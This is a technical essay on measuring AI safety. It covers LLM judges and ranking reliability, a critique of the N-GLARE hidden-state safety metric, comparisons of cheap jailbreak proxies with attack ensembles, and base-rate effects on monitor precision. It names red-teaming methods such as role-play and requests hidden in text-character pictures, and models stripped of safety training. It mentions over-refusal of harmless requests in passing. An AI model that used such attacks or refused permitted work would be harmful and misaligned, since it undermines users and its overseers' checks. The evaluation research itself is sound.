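Language-model judges are metrics too, and researchers often assume that a judge's errors on single verdicts will average out in a ranking. Han and Kim (2026) tested this assumption in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Their study was preregistered, meaning they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. They took 4,000 comparisons among nine chatbots from Chatbot Arena, each with two chatbots' responses to one request and a user's vote for the better one. Five judges from three companies evaluated every comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time. If a judge's two verdicts differed, the result counted as a tie.

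Han and Kim measured agreement on single verdicts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The median over the five judges was 0.22. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which had a median of 0.67. They had predicted a median above 0.8, so the hypothesis that rankings stay similar when the judge changes failed.

| Judge | Kappa, single verdicts | Tau, ranking of nine chatbots | Pairs of chatbots in the human order (of 36) | Pairs where more verdicts did not help (of 23) |
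|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 | 16 |

The results for the two best judges are consistent with this effect of averaging. Their kappas of 0.27 and 0.30 are low, but each chatbot took part in nearly 900 comparisons, and the resulting rankings put all but two pairs in the human order. Part of the disagreement on single verdicts comes from the voters, since each comparison has only one vote and people's tastes differ, and that noise also averages out over many comparisons.

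Han and Kim tested whether random mistakes could account for all five results. They simulated judges with the same share of ties and the same rate of agreement with the votes as each real judge, but scattered the disagreements at random over the comparisons. Every real judge's tau fell within the range that covered 95% of its simulated counterparts. Random mistakes could therefore account for the results, but with only nine chatbots, tau varies too much by chance for this test to rule out systematic mistakes.

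Other parts of the study show that the judges' mistakes were partly systematic. On a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, GPT-6 Luna rated Anthropic's chatbots 0.25 higher than the voters did, and all five judges rated Mistral's and Alibaba's lower than the voters did. The voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 judges placed it fourth.

The last column of the table shows how this affects averaging. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for the 23 pairs of chatbots whose human win rates were at least ten points from even. Flash-Lite and Haiku reliably found the human winner with 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while eight pairs required 50 or more human votes. Luna failed at every sample size on 16 pairs. On such pairs, the win rate from Luna's verdicts was either too close to even or favored the wrong chatbot, and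 when it favored the wrong one, adding verdicts only confirms the error.

Averaging over judges did not solve the problem either. A majority vote of all five had a tau of 0.78, lower than either of the two best judges alone. On comparisons where none of the three cheaper judges, one from each company, called a tie, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The excess may come as much from voters as from bias the judges share, because an unusual vote makes all the judges disagree with the voter at once.

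These results are about which answer people prefer. Harm labels follow a written definition and could be more or less consistent than preference votes, so the study gives no estimate of kappa or tau for a safety judge. It is still a counterexample to the general assumption that rankings are reliable because errors on single items cancel.

### Errors that belong to a model

Averaging cancels an error only if the error varies from prompt to prompt within a model. If a metric scores all of one model's completions four points too high, perhaps because that model's writing style raises the score, the average over a million prompts is also four points too high.

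The reliability formula can't detect this, because t² includes the model-specific errors as well as the true differences. Suppose the true differences have variance u², the errors have variance d², and the two are uncorrelated, so that t² = u² + d². As n grows, reliability approaches 1, but the correlation between the average scores and the true model averages approaches √(u²/(u² + d²)). If the errors vary as much as the true differences, that correlation never exceeds 0.71. High reliability means that a new set of prompts would give nearly the same averages, but those averages could still be wrong.

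In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) estimated how much of the error in real rankings is of this lasting kind. They measured how often a metric picks the wrong system across 1,324 pairs of translation systems, then resampled the data to estimate the error with unlimited test segments and no noise in the human ratings. BLEU's error would fall only from 14.1% of pairs to 12.7%, and BERTScore's from 10.2% to 8.6%. ROUGE's error on 136 pairs of summarization systems would fall from 29.6% to 29.4%. On these tests, more averaging would have reduced the error only slightly.

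Human ratings are right on average but noisy, while a metric has a small but consistent error. When there are few ratings or the two systems are close in quality, the metric can pick the better system more often than the ratings do.

Developers can create a model-specific error by tuning a system to score well on a particular metric, because the metric may then overrate everything the system produces. To examine this, Lavie and colleagues repeated their 2025 test on a selection of the translation systems. COMET-22's accuracy at ranking systems rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while chrF's stayed at 0.79. Such tuning may also help explain why COMET-22 was less accurate than GPT-4.1 at ranking systems, although it did better on segments.

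Errors of this kind gave two equally harmful models different scores in the case from Chouldechova and colleagues, and they can also make a good detector rank two models wrongly. In an invented example, a judge reads 10,000 completions from each of two models, one per prompt. It catches 90% of the harmful completions from both, but its false positive rate is 2% on Model A and 15% on Model B, perhaps because B often adds long warnings to harmless answers.

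| Invented data | Harmful | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | True harm rate | Measured harm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 10% | 10.8% | 83% |
| Model B | 500 | 450 | 1,425 | 5% | 18.8% | 24% |

The judge is useful within each model. Even on B, a flagged completion is nearly five times as likely to be harmful as a random one, and the 1,875 flagged completions include nine tenths of the harmful ones. But B's measured rate of harm is higher than A's, even though B produces harmful completions half as often. The ranking is wrong whenever the judge's false positive rate on B exceeds about 6.6%. Because most completions are harmless, a modest rise in the false positive rate adds more flags than B's lower rate of harm removes.

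Collecting more prompts makes this ranking error more likely. With 100 prompts per model, the metric would still rank the models correctly by chance about 6% of the time, but with 1,000 it almost never would.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates on each model can undo the distortion. The measured rate is recall × h + false positive rate × (1 − h), where h is the true harm rate. Solving for h gives

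h = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate),

which is (0.108 − 0.02)/0.88 = 10% for A and (0.1875 − 0.15)/0.75 = 5% for B. The error rates have to come from completions of each model that people have labelled. Using the average false positive rate of 8.5% for both models would give harm rates of 2.8% for A and 12.6% for B, and the ranking would still be wrong.

Translation researchers have a similar problem with languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of controlled quality and found that the metrics' scores are biased between languages, so averages over languages disagree with human judgment. It proposes aligning the score distributions across languages, which works because the test set holds quality equal across them. Without such a control, applying the same adjustment to models would erase real differences in harm, as separate cutoffs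 do.

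## Reading a claim that a metric agrees with red-team results

N-GLARE, which ranks models by their internal representations, is a good worked example because it scores only whole models. Lin and colleagues released it in November 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026 without changing its central claim.

### From hidden states to one score

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. N-GLARE uses the hidden states just before the model would begin its response, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Lin and colleagues record them under four conditions:

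- Benign: ordinary conversations.
- Jailbreak: conversations designed to draw out harmful content.
- Plain query: the harmful request behind a jailbreak, put openly and repeatedly.
- Ideal refusal: the user's side of a jailbreak conversation, with a fixed refusal in place of the assistant's response.

Lin and colleagues average the hidden states within three groups of layers (lower, middle and upper). The successive values of each average over a conversation form a trajectory. They rescale every trajectory to run from 0 to 1 so that they can compare conversations of different lengths.

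They then find the few directions in which the benign hidden states vary most. The part of a hidden state that these directions can't reproduce is its residual, which points away from benign behaviour. The turning angle is the angle between the residual and the trajectory's next step. If the benign states all lay along a horizontal line and the current state were above it, the residual would point straight up. A step straight up would have an angle of 0°, a step parallel to the line 90°, and a step straight down 180°. An angle below 90° therefore means the conversation is moving further from the benign states.

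Next, they cut the trajectories into slices and pool the angles from all conversations under one condition. They compare two conditions in a slice using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each distribution lies from an equal mixture of the two. Measured in bits, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose 80% of the jailbreak angles in a slice and 20% of the benign ones are below 90°. Half of the mixture is then below 90°, and the divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28. They sum the divergence over slices and average over the three groups of layers to get the Jensen–Shannon separability (JSS) of the two conditions.

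The final score is the plain average of two ratios:

- JSS(jailbreak, benign) / JSS(plain query, benign)
- the lowest JSS(jailbreak, ideal refusal) in any slice / the highest in any slice

The first ratio is high when disguised requests stand out from benign conversation nearly as clearly as open ones do. The second is high when jailbreaks and refusals stay apart throughout the conversation instead of converging at the end. Lin and colleagues interpret that convergence as the jailbreak succeeding. A higher score is supposed to mean a safer model. But the first ratio is 0.5 whether the two separations are 2 and 4 or 0.2 and 0.4, so a model whose hidden states barely distinguish even open harmful requests from benign conversation can still score well on it. The first ratio also has no upper limit, while the second can't exceed 1, so giving them equal weight doesn't ensure they affect the ranking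 equally.

### The comparison with red teaming

Lin and colleagues say they tested over 40 models, but they tabulate 36. They red-teamed the models using 20 attacks, such as role-play and requests hidden in pictures made of text characters, and one test without an attack, with over 7,000 test cases in total. They averaged each model's 21 results into a single safety score, then used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking by safety score with the metric's ranking.

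They plot the values of tau without printing them, and describe them as consistently high, with p-values far below the usual thresholds. A low p-value is evidence only that tau isn't zero, so anyone who wants to use the metric also needs the values of tau. With 36 independent models, for example, a tau of 0.23 gives a p-value below 0.05, even though the two rankings agree on only about 61% of pairs.

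To test stability, Lin and colleagues ranked ten models using four different collections of jailbreak conversations. Between pairs of collections, the rankings had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.72 and a mean Kendall correlation of 0.54. Ten models make 45 pairs, so switching collections reverses the order of about ten pairs on average. Switching the benign conversations had a similar effect (0.70 and 0.52).

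Lin and colleagues call these rankings highly consistent, but the correlations are low enough to limit how closely a score from one collection can agree with red-team results. If we treat 0.72 as the reliability of such a score, its expected correlation with even a perfectly reliable red-team result is at most √0.72, or about 0.85. Averaging the score over several collections would raise that maximum.

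### A score for models but not for prompts

The paper's problem statement calls for a function that takes a model and an input and estimates whether the model handles that input safely. JSS instead gives each model a single score for all its prompts. It compares distributions of turning angles over whole sets of conversations, because one conversation supplies only a few angles.

A developer could build a prompt-level score from the same angles, for example by checking whether they look more like the jailbreak distribution or the benign one. That would be a new metric that needs its own test. It's also unclear whether a larger or smaller separation from benign conversation would indicate danger. When N-GLARE is used to compare models, a wide separation counts as a sign of safety. But plain harmful requests also diverge quickly from benign conversation within a single model, which Lin and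 colleagues interpret as the start of a refusal. The model might therefore refuse the prompts with the widest separation, while a successful jailbreak might stay closer to benign conversation.

Lin and colleagues also report correlations of 0.70, 0.56 and 0.54, one for each group of layers, between the separation of jailbreaks from refusals and the model's tendency to produce refusal words. Each data point is a stage of the conversation, so the correlations show that the two quantities rise and fall together as jailbreaks proceed, but not which jailbreaks succeed.

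The other result comes from a small classifier that sorted hidden states from Llama models into early, middle and late stages of a jailbreak. It separated pairs of stages with scores between 0.85 and 0.97, and these scores fell to about 0.33 after the researchers removed the models' safety training. This classifier works on individual hidden states, but it detects the stage of the attack, not whether the completion will be harmful.

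### What an average over attacks hides

Lin and colleagues list the results for each attack in an appendix but compare their score only with the average. A metric can agree closely with an average but not with every test in it, because the tests on which models differ most have the largest effect on how the average ranks models.

For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the results of six models on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University. The table shows the average score and the scores on two of the tests. HarmBench measures resistance to harmful requests, and XSTest mainly checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Higher scores are better.

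| Model | Average of five tests | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

HarmBench scores run from 0.40 to 0.98, while every score on the other four tests is at least 0.92. The average therefore correlates at over 0.99 with HarmBench but only at about 0.1 with XSTest. Even a metric that reproduced the average perfectly would be almost useless for predicting XSTest scores. The averages also understate how much the models differ under attack. Grok-4 averages 0.84 but scores 0.40 on HarmBench.

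Similarly, a few attacks that split the models widely could determine most of N-GLARE's red-team ranking. A buyer who worries about one kind of attack should ask for the metric's correlation with that attack alone. (The choice of judge matters too: Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, found that reported vulnerability scores can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the evaluator.)

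### Choosing the formula and the models

Lin and colleagues derived and tested their two ratios in the same experiment, and they mention no models set aside for a final check. They measure separation for four pairs of conditions, both over the whole conversation and over its early part. Those eight numbers can form 56 ratios, not counting those that use minimums, maximums or weights. They don't report how many combinations they tried.

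Trying many formulas and keeping the best one inflates the correlation. Suppose a researcher tries 20 scores that are unrelated to safety or to each other. On average, the best of them will have a correlation of about 0.3 with the red-team results over 36 models, and about 0.7 over eight models. With 36 models, this selection is unlikely to produce strong agreement by chance alone, but it could make a mediocre metric look good. The researcher can avoid this inflation by settling on a formula and then testing it on new models. Many are available, since all 36 models in the table are from 2025 or earlier.

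The choice of models matters in the same way. Lin and colleagues report near-perfect agreement within small subsets of models and a mild decline in tau as they add more. If the subsets were random, the expected tau would be the same at every size (ignoring ties), because Kendall's tau is an average over pairs and each pair is equally likely to be included. The small subsets must therefore differ from the full set in some way.

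Lin and colleagues plot the rankings separately for six families of models, so the difference could arise because their metric works better within a family than across families. But subsets selected because the rankings agree would be worthless as evidence. Even if a metric ranked 36 models at random, someone who knew the red-team results could usually pick out about nine models that it had ranked in the same order as the red-team results.

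### Confidence intervals and model families

Agreement over a small number of models is imprecise, even if nobody has selected anything. Published correlations of this kind are often high. For instance, *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* reports a linear correlation of 0.86 between attacks that need little compute and a set that needs much more.

Suppose a study reports a Pearson correlation of 0.87. Correlations can't exceed 1, so the error is lopsided, and statisticians first convert r with Fisher's transformation:

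z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

Here z is 1.333. Its standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of independent models. With 33 models, the standard error is 1/√30, or 0.183, and the 95% interval for z is 1.333 ± 1.96 standard errors, or 0.975 to 1.691. Converting these limits back to correlations gives an interval of 0.75 to 0.93.

| Independent models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.87 |
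|---|---|
| 8 | 0.43 to 0.98 |
| 13 | 0.61 to 0.96 |
| 33 | 0.75 to 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.81 to 0.91 |

*GRE Score* proposes a metric based on refusal scores and reports that it ranks eight models consistently with an attack-based ranking. With only eight models, if the correlation were 0.87, the true relationship could be anything from modest to almost perfect.

The table assumes that the models are independent, which is rarely true. Of the 36 models that Lin and colleagues tabulate, 25 have Qwen, Llama or Gemma in their names. Some are different sizes of the same release, and others are Qwen or Llama models that another company trained further. Related models share training data and methods, so they are likely to be similar in both safety and the geometry of their hidden states.

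As a rough illustration, suppose the 36 models formed six families of six, and any two models in a family had a correlation of 0.6 in both their metric scores and their harm rates. The variance of the estimated correlation would then be about 1 + 5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 2.8 times as large as with independent models. The 36 models would provide only about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the interval for the 0.87 correlation would widen from 0.76–0.93 to 0.61–0.96. The 0.6 is invented, but a researcher can estimate the actual within-family correlations from the data, or leave out one family at a time to see whether the overall correlation persists.

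Robinson's problem can also arise one level up, between model families and the individual models in them. If Llama models happened to be safer than Qwen models and also had different hidden-state geometry, a metric that only distinguished the families would correlate with safety across all the models but wouldn't help in choosing between two Llama models. Lin and colleagues plotted six families separately and found almost identical orders within families, which is evidence that N-GLARE doesn't have this problem. But each family contains only a few models, and a perfect ranking of four models occurs by chance one time in 24. With six families of four, a useless metric would rank at least one family perfectly about 22% of the time.

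### Close competitors

The same metric can correlate strongly with red-team results across a varied set of models and weakly across a set of similar models. Suppose harm rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across models, and the metric estimates each model's harm rate with a random error that has a standard deviation of 11.3 points. The expected correlation is √(20²/(20² + 11.3²)), or 0.87. The error stays the same in every row below, and only the spread of harm rates changes.

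| Standard deviation of harm rates (invented) | Expected correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.87 | 84% |
| 10 points | 0.66 | 73% |
| 5 points | 0.40 | 63% |
| 2 points | 0.17 | 56% |

The last column assumes normal distributions. In the most varied set, the metric correctly orders two models 97% of the time when their harm rates differ by 30 points, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 5 points, even though its correlation over the whole set is 0.87.

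The models in the N-GLARE table range from half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and span several generations, so the set probably contains many easy pairs. Researchers can make a test even easier by adding models whose safety training they have removed, much as Landesberg's deliberately unhelpful answers raised his judge's correlation. Lin and colleagues use such models in some illustrations, but none of the 36 models in the table has a name that marks it as one.

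Testing the metric on a varied set of models is appropriate for someone who has to screen a varied set. For a choice among close competitors, the typical error in points of harm rate is more useful than the correlation, because it doesn't depend on how widely the models' harm rates vary. With a typical error of 11.3 points, the metric can't reliably show which of two models is safer when their harm rates differ by 5 points.

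### Comparing checkpoints

Lin and colleagues want a low-compute way to check a model after training it or changing its safety measures. They note that earlier methods based on hidden states classify single inputs and usually work on only one model, and they designed N-GLARE to allow comparisons between models and between checkpoints. They don't test it as a filter, so it would be unfair to criticize it for failing as one.

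The saving is plausible. Ordinary automated red teaming needs one model to write attacks, another to respond and a third to judge the responses. N-GLARE runs stored conversations through the model under test, so it doesn't need to generate attacks, responses or judgments. The exact ratio depends on how tokens (words or pieces of words) are counted. Lin and colleagues count one pass through the model as one token, however long the conversation.

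However, checkpoints from one training run often differ only slightly, so the test on 36 different models is weak evidence for this use. In a more relevant experiment, Lin and colleagues trained many versions of a single model, some to favour safe responses and others to favour harmful ones. They used direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more likely. They tracked JSS alongside the refusal rate, measured by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the rate of unsafe responses according to a judge model. JSS moved in a consistent direction relative to each.

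They conclude that JSS gives early warning of a decline in safety. When they trained for safety, the separation between jailbreaks and refusals changed before the refusal rate in 74% of runs, by a median of 4.4 training steps. JSS had no such lead over the rate of unsafe responses, changing first in 45% of runs and second in 48%. When they trained towards harm, the case that matters most for a warning, they report a lag between JSS and the behavioural measures in about 76% of runs.

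These results support using JSS to follow the direction of a training run, but a developer choosing between two neighbouring checkpoints also needs to know how often JSS and a full red-team test agree on which is safer, and the results don't show that. Both JSS and the behavioural measures drift as training proceeds, and two quantities that drift steadily will correlate over a whole run even if their changes between neighbouring checkpoints are unrelated.

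## Working out what a model-level result implies for a single prompt

In February 2025, Tim Beyer and three colleagues tested whether an attack that takes very little compute could replace a compute-heavy one when ranking models. Their paper, *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, covers 33 open models and 300 harmful prompts. The compute-heavy attack was an ensemble of six automated methods that made 727 attempts on each prompt in each model, over seven million in all. The proxy that took the least compute was plain prompting, which meant sending the harmful request once, unmodified. An attempt succeeded only if two automatic judges both labelled the completion harmful, and a prompt counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. The ensemble took about 29 minutes per prompt on one high-end chip, and plain prompting took about a second.

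Across models from six families, the success rates of plain prompting and of the ensemble had a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Two more elaborate proxies reached only 0.90 and 0.79. Yet plain prompting seldom worked. Its success rate was generally below 5%, except on models so weak that the ensemble broke nearly every prompt. It ranked models best only with 50 prompts or more, because on a smaller set it often had no successes at all against the more robust models. (The variety of the models also helps, as *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes for search systems.)

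Beyer and colleagues report success rates for whole models, but not which prompts each attack broke. Someone who has to find the dangerous prompts for one model therefore needs to work out what two percentages imply about individual prompts.

### Limits on the overlap

Suppose a metric flags a share a of one model's prompts, and a share b of the prompts are harmful. The prompts that are both flagged and harmful can't outnumber either group, so their share is at most the smaller of a and b. The prompts that are flagged, harmful or both make up a + b minus the overlap. That total can't exceed 1, so the overlap is at least a + b − 1:

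max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ overlap ≤ min(a, b)

Duncan and Davis published these limits in 1953, three years after Robinson's article, as a way to use group data without assumptions. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) extends them from yes-or-no labels to scores between 0 and 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that plain prompting breaks 4% of 300 prompts and the ensemble breaks 80%. That is 12 prompts and 240 prompts, so the number that both break is between 0 and 12. Plain prompting therefore exposes at most 12 of the 240 prompts that the ensemble breaks, or 5%. This limit holds however high the correlation across models is, and only a different flag rate can raise it, for instance if the tester samples many completions per prompt and flags the prompt when any of them is harmful.

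Given only the two rates, the precision of plain prompting could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. It's probably near 100%, since a model that complies with a plain request will usually comply with at least one of 727 disguised ones. Even then, a red-teamer who relied on plain prompting would miss 228 breakable prompts.

Guaranteeing a minimum recall requires a very high flag rate. The lowest possible recall is the lower limit divided by b, or 1 − (1 − a)/b.

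| Harm rate | Flag rate above which some overlap is certain | Flag rate needed to guarantee 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 80% | 20% | 92% |

A filter that flags 98% of everything is of little use, and its guaranteed recall isn't evidence of skill. Flagging at random gives an average overlap of ab, which always lies within the limits because it can't exceed a or b, and it exceeds a + b − 1 by (1 − a)(1 − b), which is never negative. Flag rates and harm rates therefore can't rule out that a metric picks prompts at random within every model, however many models there are and however well the metric ranks them.

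Working model by model gives tighter limits than pooling. In the earlier invented table where detection was reversed, the metric flagged 150 of 300 prompts and 78 were harmful, so the pooled limits on the overlap are 0 and 78. The limits for the separate models are 0 to 5, 0 to 20 and 43 to 53, which add up to 43 to 78. The true overlap was 50. The lower limit of 43 comes entirely from Model C, where the metric flagged 90% of prompts. This guarantees a recall of at least 81% on C, which is lower than the 90% expected from flagging the same share of prompts at random.

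Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, narrow such limits by assuming only the direction of certain relationships. They used county totals to compare Covid-19 vaccination among Democrats and Republicans. They assumed that the difference between the parties within a county has the same sign as the difference between more and less Republican counties for people of the same party. This narrowed the range for the gap between the parties by about 67% and excluded zero.

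For a safety metric, the same assumption would be that if flagged and unflagged prompts are both more harmful in models with more flags, then flagged prompts are also more harmful than unflagged ones within a model. The table with reversed detection is a counterexample. Elzayn and colleagues supported their assumption with vaccination records for about a million individuals, so even these limits depend partly on individual data.

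### Goodman's regression

Leo Goodman, writing in the same volume of the same journal as Duncan and Davis, showed how a stronger assumption yields a single answer instead of a range. For a metric that flags prompts, the method starts from the equation used earlier to correct a judge's errors. If a model's harm rate is h, then

flag rate = false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × h.

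If recall and the false positive rate are the same in every model, plotting flag rates against harm rates (h) puts the models on a straight line. The line's height at h = 0 is the false positive rate and its height at h = 1 is the recall, so we can find both without looking at individual prompts. Suppose three models have harm rates of 0.5%, 5% and 20% and flag rates of 2.44%, 6.4% and 19.6%. The line through them is at 2% when h = 0 and 90% when h = 1, so the metric has a false positive rate of 2% and a recall of 90%.

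Recall and the false positive rate don't have to be exactly equal across models. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) prove in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* that the method works if the rates inside a group are on average unrelated to the group's make-up and size. Here each model is a group, so the two rates may vary between models as long as they don't tend to be higher or lower in more harmful models.

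The earlier example of a perfect ranking with no detection breaks this condition, because recall rose with the harm rate, from 2% to 30%. Goodman's method would still give a recall of 100% and no false positives, since the line runs from 0 to 1 and fits perfectly. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018) argues that such measures of fit are meaningless as validation, though most applications of the method offer them for that purpose.

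In the table with reversed detection, the regression puts the metric's recall at 168%, which is impossible and so at least gives a warning that the assumption may be wrong. This check is unreliable, though, because the assumption can fail without producing impossible values, and sampling noise can produce them even when it holds.

In real data, a relationship between groups can also reverse among individuals. Kuriwaki and McCartan describe the 1968 presidential election in North Carolina, where the segregationist George Wallace won more votes in counties with more Black residents. In a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters reported voting for him. White voters supported him more strongly in the counties where more Black people lived.

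In a voting rights case against Los Angeles County, the plaintiffs argued that Hispanic and other residents voted very differently. Because the ballot is secret, they based this on Goodman's regression, applied to precinct totals. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990), who were consultants to the county, replaced Goodman's assumption in *Ecological regression and voting rights* with the assumption that people in one precinct vote alike whatever their ethnicity. One version of their "neighbourhood model" fits the same line to the same data. In a precinct with 50 Hispanic and 450 other registered voters, both methods predict 42.5 votes for a Hispanic candidate for sheriff, but Goodman's attributes 9.2 of them to Hispanic voters and the neighbourhood model attributes 4.25.

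Precinct totals can't settle which is right. Party registration, which is on record for individuals, allowed a check on a related question. The share of Democrats was 13 points higher among Hispanic voters than among others. Goodman's regression put the gap at 30 points and the neighbourhood model put it at 6.5, so both were wrong, in opposite directions. (In another contest, the regression put a candidate's support among Hispanic voters at 231%.)

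For a safety metric, the neighbourhood model assumes that the metric flags at random within each language model, while Goodman's regression assumes that its error rates are the same in every language model. Someone who has only model averages can therefore fit one line and conclude either that the metric detects harm well or that it doesn't detect harm at all, depending on which assumption they make.

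### Why language models are likely to break the assumption

Whatever makes one model more harmful than another, such as its training data or safety training, may also change the style of the completions that a metric scores. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's output could raise a safety judge's rate of missed harm by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. *A Coin Flip for Safety* balanced its sample so that guessing would be right half the time. On openly harmful requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's completions and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

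Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the slope of the line, recall minus the false positive rate, separately for two models. The judge had to recognize correct answers instead of harmful ones. The slopes were similar on mathematics questions, at 0.64 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but on biology questions they were 0.18 and 0.53. When Fiedler used the same error rates to correct both models' biology results, Gemma appeared 22 points less accurate than Qwen, although it was actually 5 points more accurate.

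Restricting the regression to similar models makes the assumption more plausible but leaves less variation in harm rates to estimate the slope from. Recall is especially hard to estimate because it requires extending the line to a harm rate of 100%, far above the rate of most real models. Suppose 30 models have harm rates averaging 5% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and their flag rates scatter around the line by 1.5 points. Even if the assumption holds, the recall estimate is uncertain by about 18 points either way.

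### The model's harm rate as a prior

Model averages do support one inference about a single completion. If one model's harm rate is 5% and another's is 0.5%, a random completion from the first is ten times as likely to be harmful. The harm rate is a prior, meaning the probability of harm before anyone looks at the completion itself. Bayes' rule combines it with the metric's error rates to give the precision of a flag:

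precision = recall × h / (recall × h + false positive rate × (1 − h))

The table shows the results of applying one filter, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, to 10,000 completions from each of three hypothetical models.

| Model's harm rate | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Precision | Harm rate among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 199 | 18% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 70% | 0.5% |
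| 20% | 1,800 | 160 | 92% | 2.5% |

A flag from the same filter is probably a false alarm on the first model and probably correct on the other two. An operator who switches to a safer model should therefore expect a larger share of flags to be false alarms, even though the filter is as good as before.

Writing the rule in odds separates the two kinds of evidence. At a harm rate of 5%, the odds of harm are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false positive rate, here 0.90/0.02 = 45, which raises them to 45 to 19, a 70% probability of harm. The starting odds come from the model-level result, but the factor of 45 has to come from a test within the model. If a metric flags at random, the factor is 1 and a flag doesn't change the odds.

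Precision on a test set can therefore be very misleading. If half the completions in the set are harmful, the filter in the table has a precision of 98%. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which tests language-model judges on hidden manipulation, found that GPT-4.1's precision fell sharply when only 5% of cases were positive. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools that check citations, found that GPT-5.1's precision was 4% at a base rate of 2%. By the odds rule, its flags only about doubled the odds that a citation was bad. The tools rank in the same order at any base rate, because recall and the false positive rate don't depend on it, but their precision changes.

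*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict unethical actions, fixes the base rate at 8% and requires at least 75% recall and 70% precision. No model it evaluated met both requirements. At 75% recall, the false positive rate would have to be below 2.8% to reach the required precision.

A good ranking gives the order of the models' harm rates but not their size, so it doesn't supply a prior. Plain prompting ranked models well even where its success rate was a small fraction of the ensemble's. An attack success rate isn't a prior for one completion either, because it can be high even when each attempt rarely succeeds. If 727 independent attempts on each prompt each had a 0.22% chance of success, they would break 80% of prompts. A harm rate measured on red-team prompts will usually be far too high for ordinary traffic, where most requests are innocent.

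The metric's flag rate is also a poor substitute for the harm rate. In the table, the first two models have flag rates of 2.4% and 6.4%, so a tenfold difference in harm rates looks less than threefold. When false positives become too common to ignore, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies the earlier correction for a judge's errors. That correction needs error rates for the model in question, so it brings back the problem that Fiedler found.

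### Whether a good ranking implies some detection

A defender of the metric might argue that if models' average scores track harm, the metric must be responding to something real in each completion, because those averages are calculated from the scores of individual completions.

This is correct under Goodman's assumption. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a judge with two possible labels ranks models correctly, given unlimited data, if it is better than random and has the same error rates on every model. This follows from the equation for the flag rate, whose slope is recall minus the false positive rate. When the slope is positive, a higher rate of harm always gives a higher flag rate. Conversely, if the error rates are the same on every model and the metric ranks the models correctly, recall must exceed the false positive rate.

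But recall may be only slightly higher than the false positive rate. Suppose recall is 3% and the false positive rate is 2% on every model. With 200,000 completions from each of two models, the metric would rank a model with a harm rate of 20% above one with a harm rate of 5% more than 99.9% of the time. On the second model, a flag would raise the probability that a completion is harmful from 5% to only 7%, and the metric would miss 97% of harmful completions.

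Real judges of answer quality do better than this, but they too are less reliable on single answers than on whole models. The two best judges in Han and Kim's study ranked chatbots almost as people did but agreed only weakly with people's individual votes. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) likewise found language-model judges more dependable for choosing between models than for assessing single answers to mathematics problems, and advised against relying fully on individual verdicts.

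Vossler and colleagues also prove that with three or more labels, even equal error rates don't guarantee a correct ranking. For example, suppose completions can be harmless (0), partly harmful (1) or fully harmful (2), and a judge scores harmless and fully harmful completions correctly but gives partly harmful ones an average of only 0.1. If all of one model's completions are partly harmful, its true average is 1 and its measured average is 0.1. If another model's completions are 40% fully harmful and 60% harmless, its true and measured averages are both 0.8. The judge wrongly ranks the second model as more harmful, even though its error rates are the same for both models and it gives more harmful completions higher scores on average.

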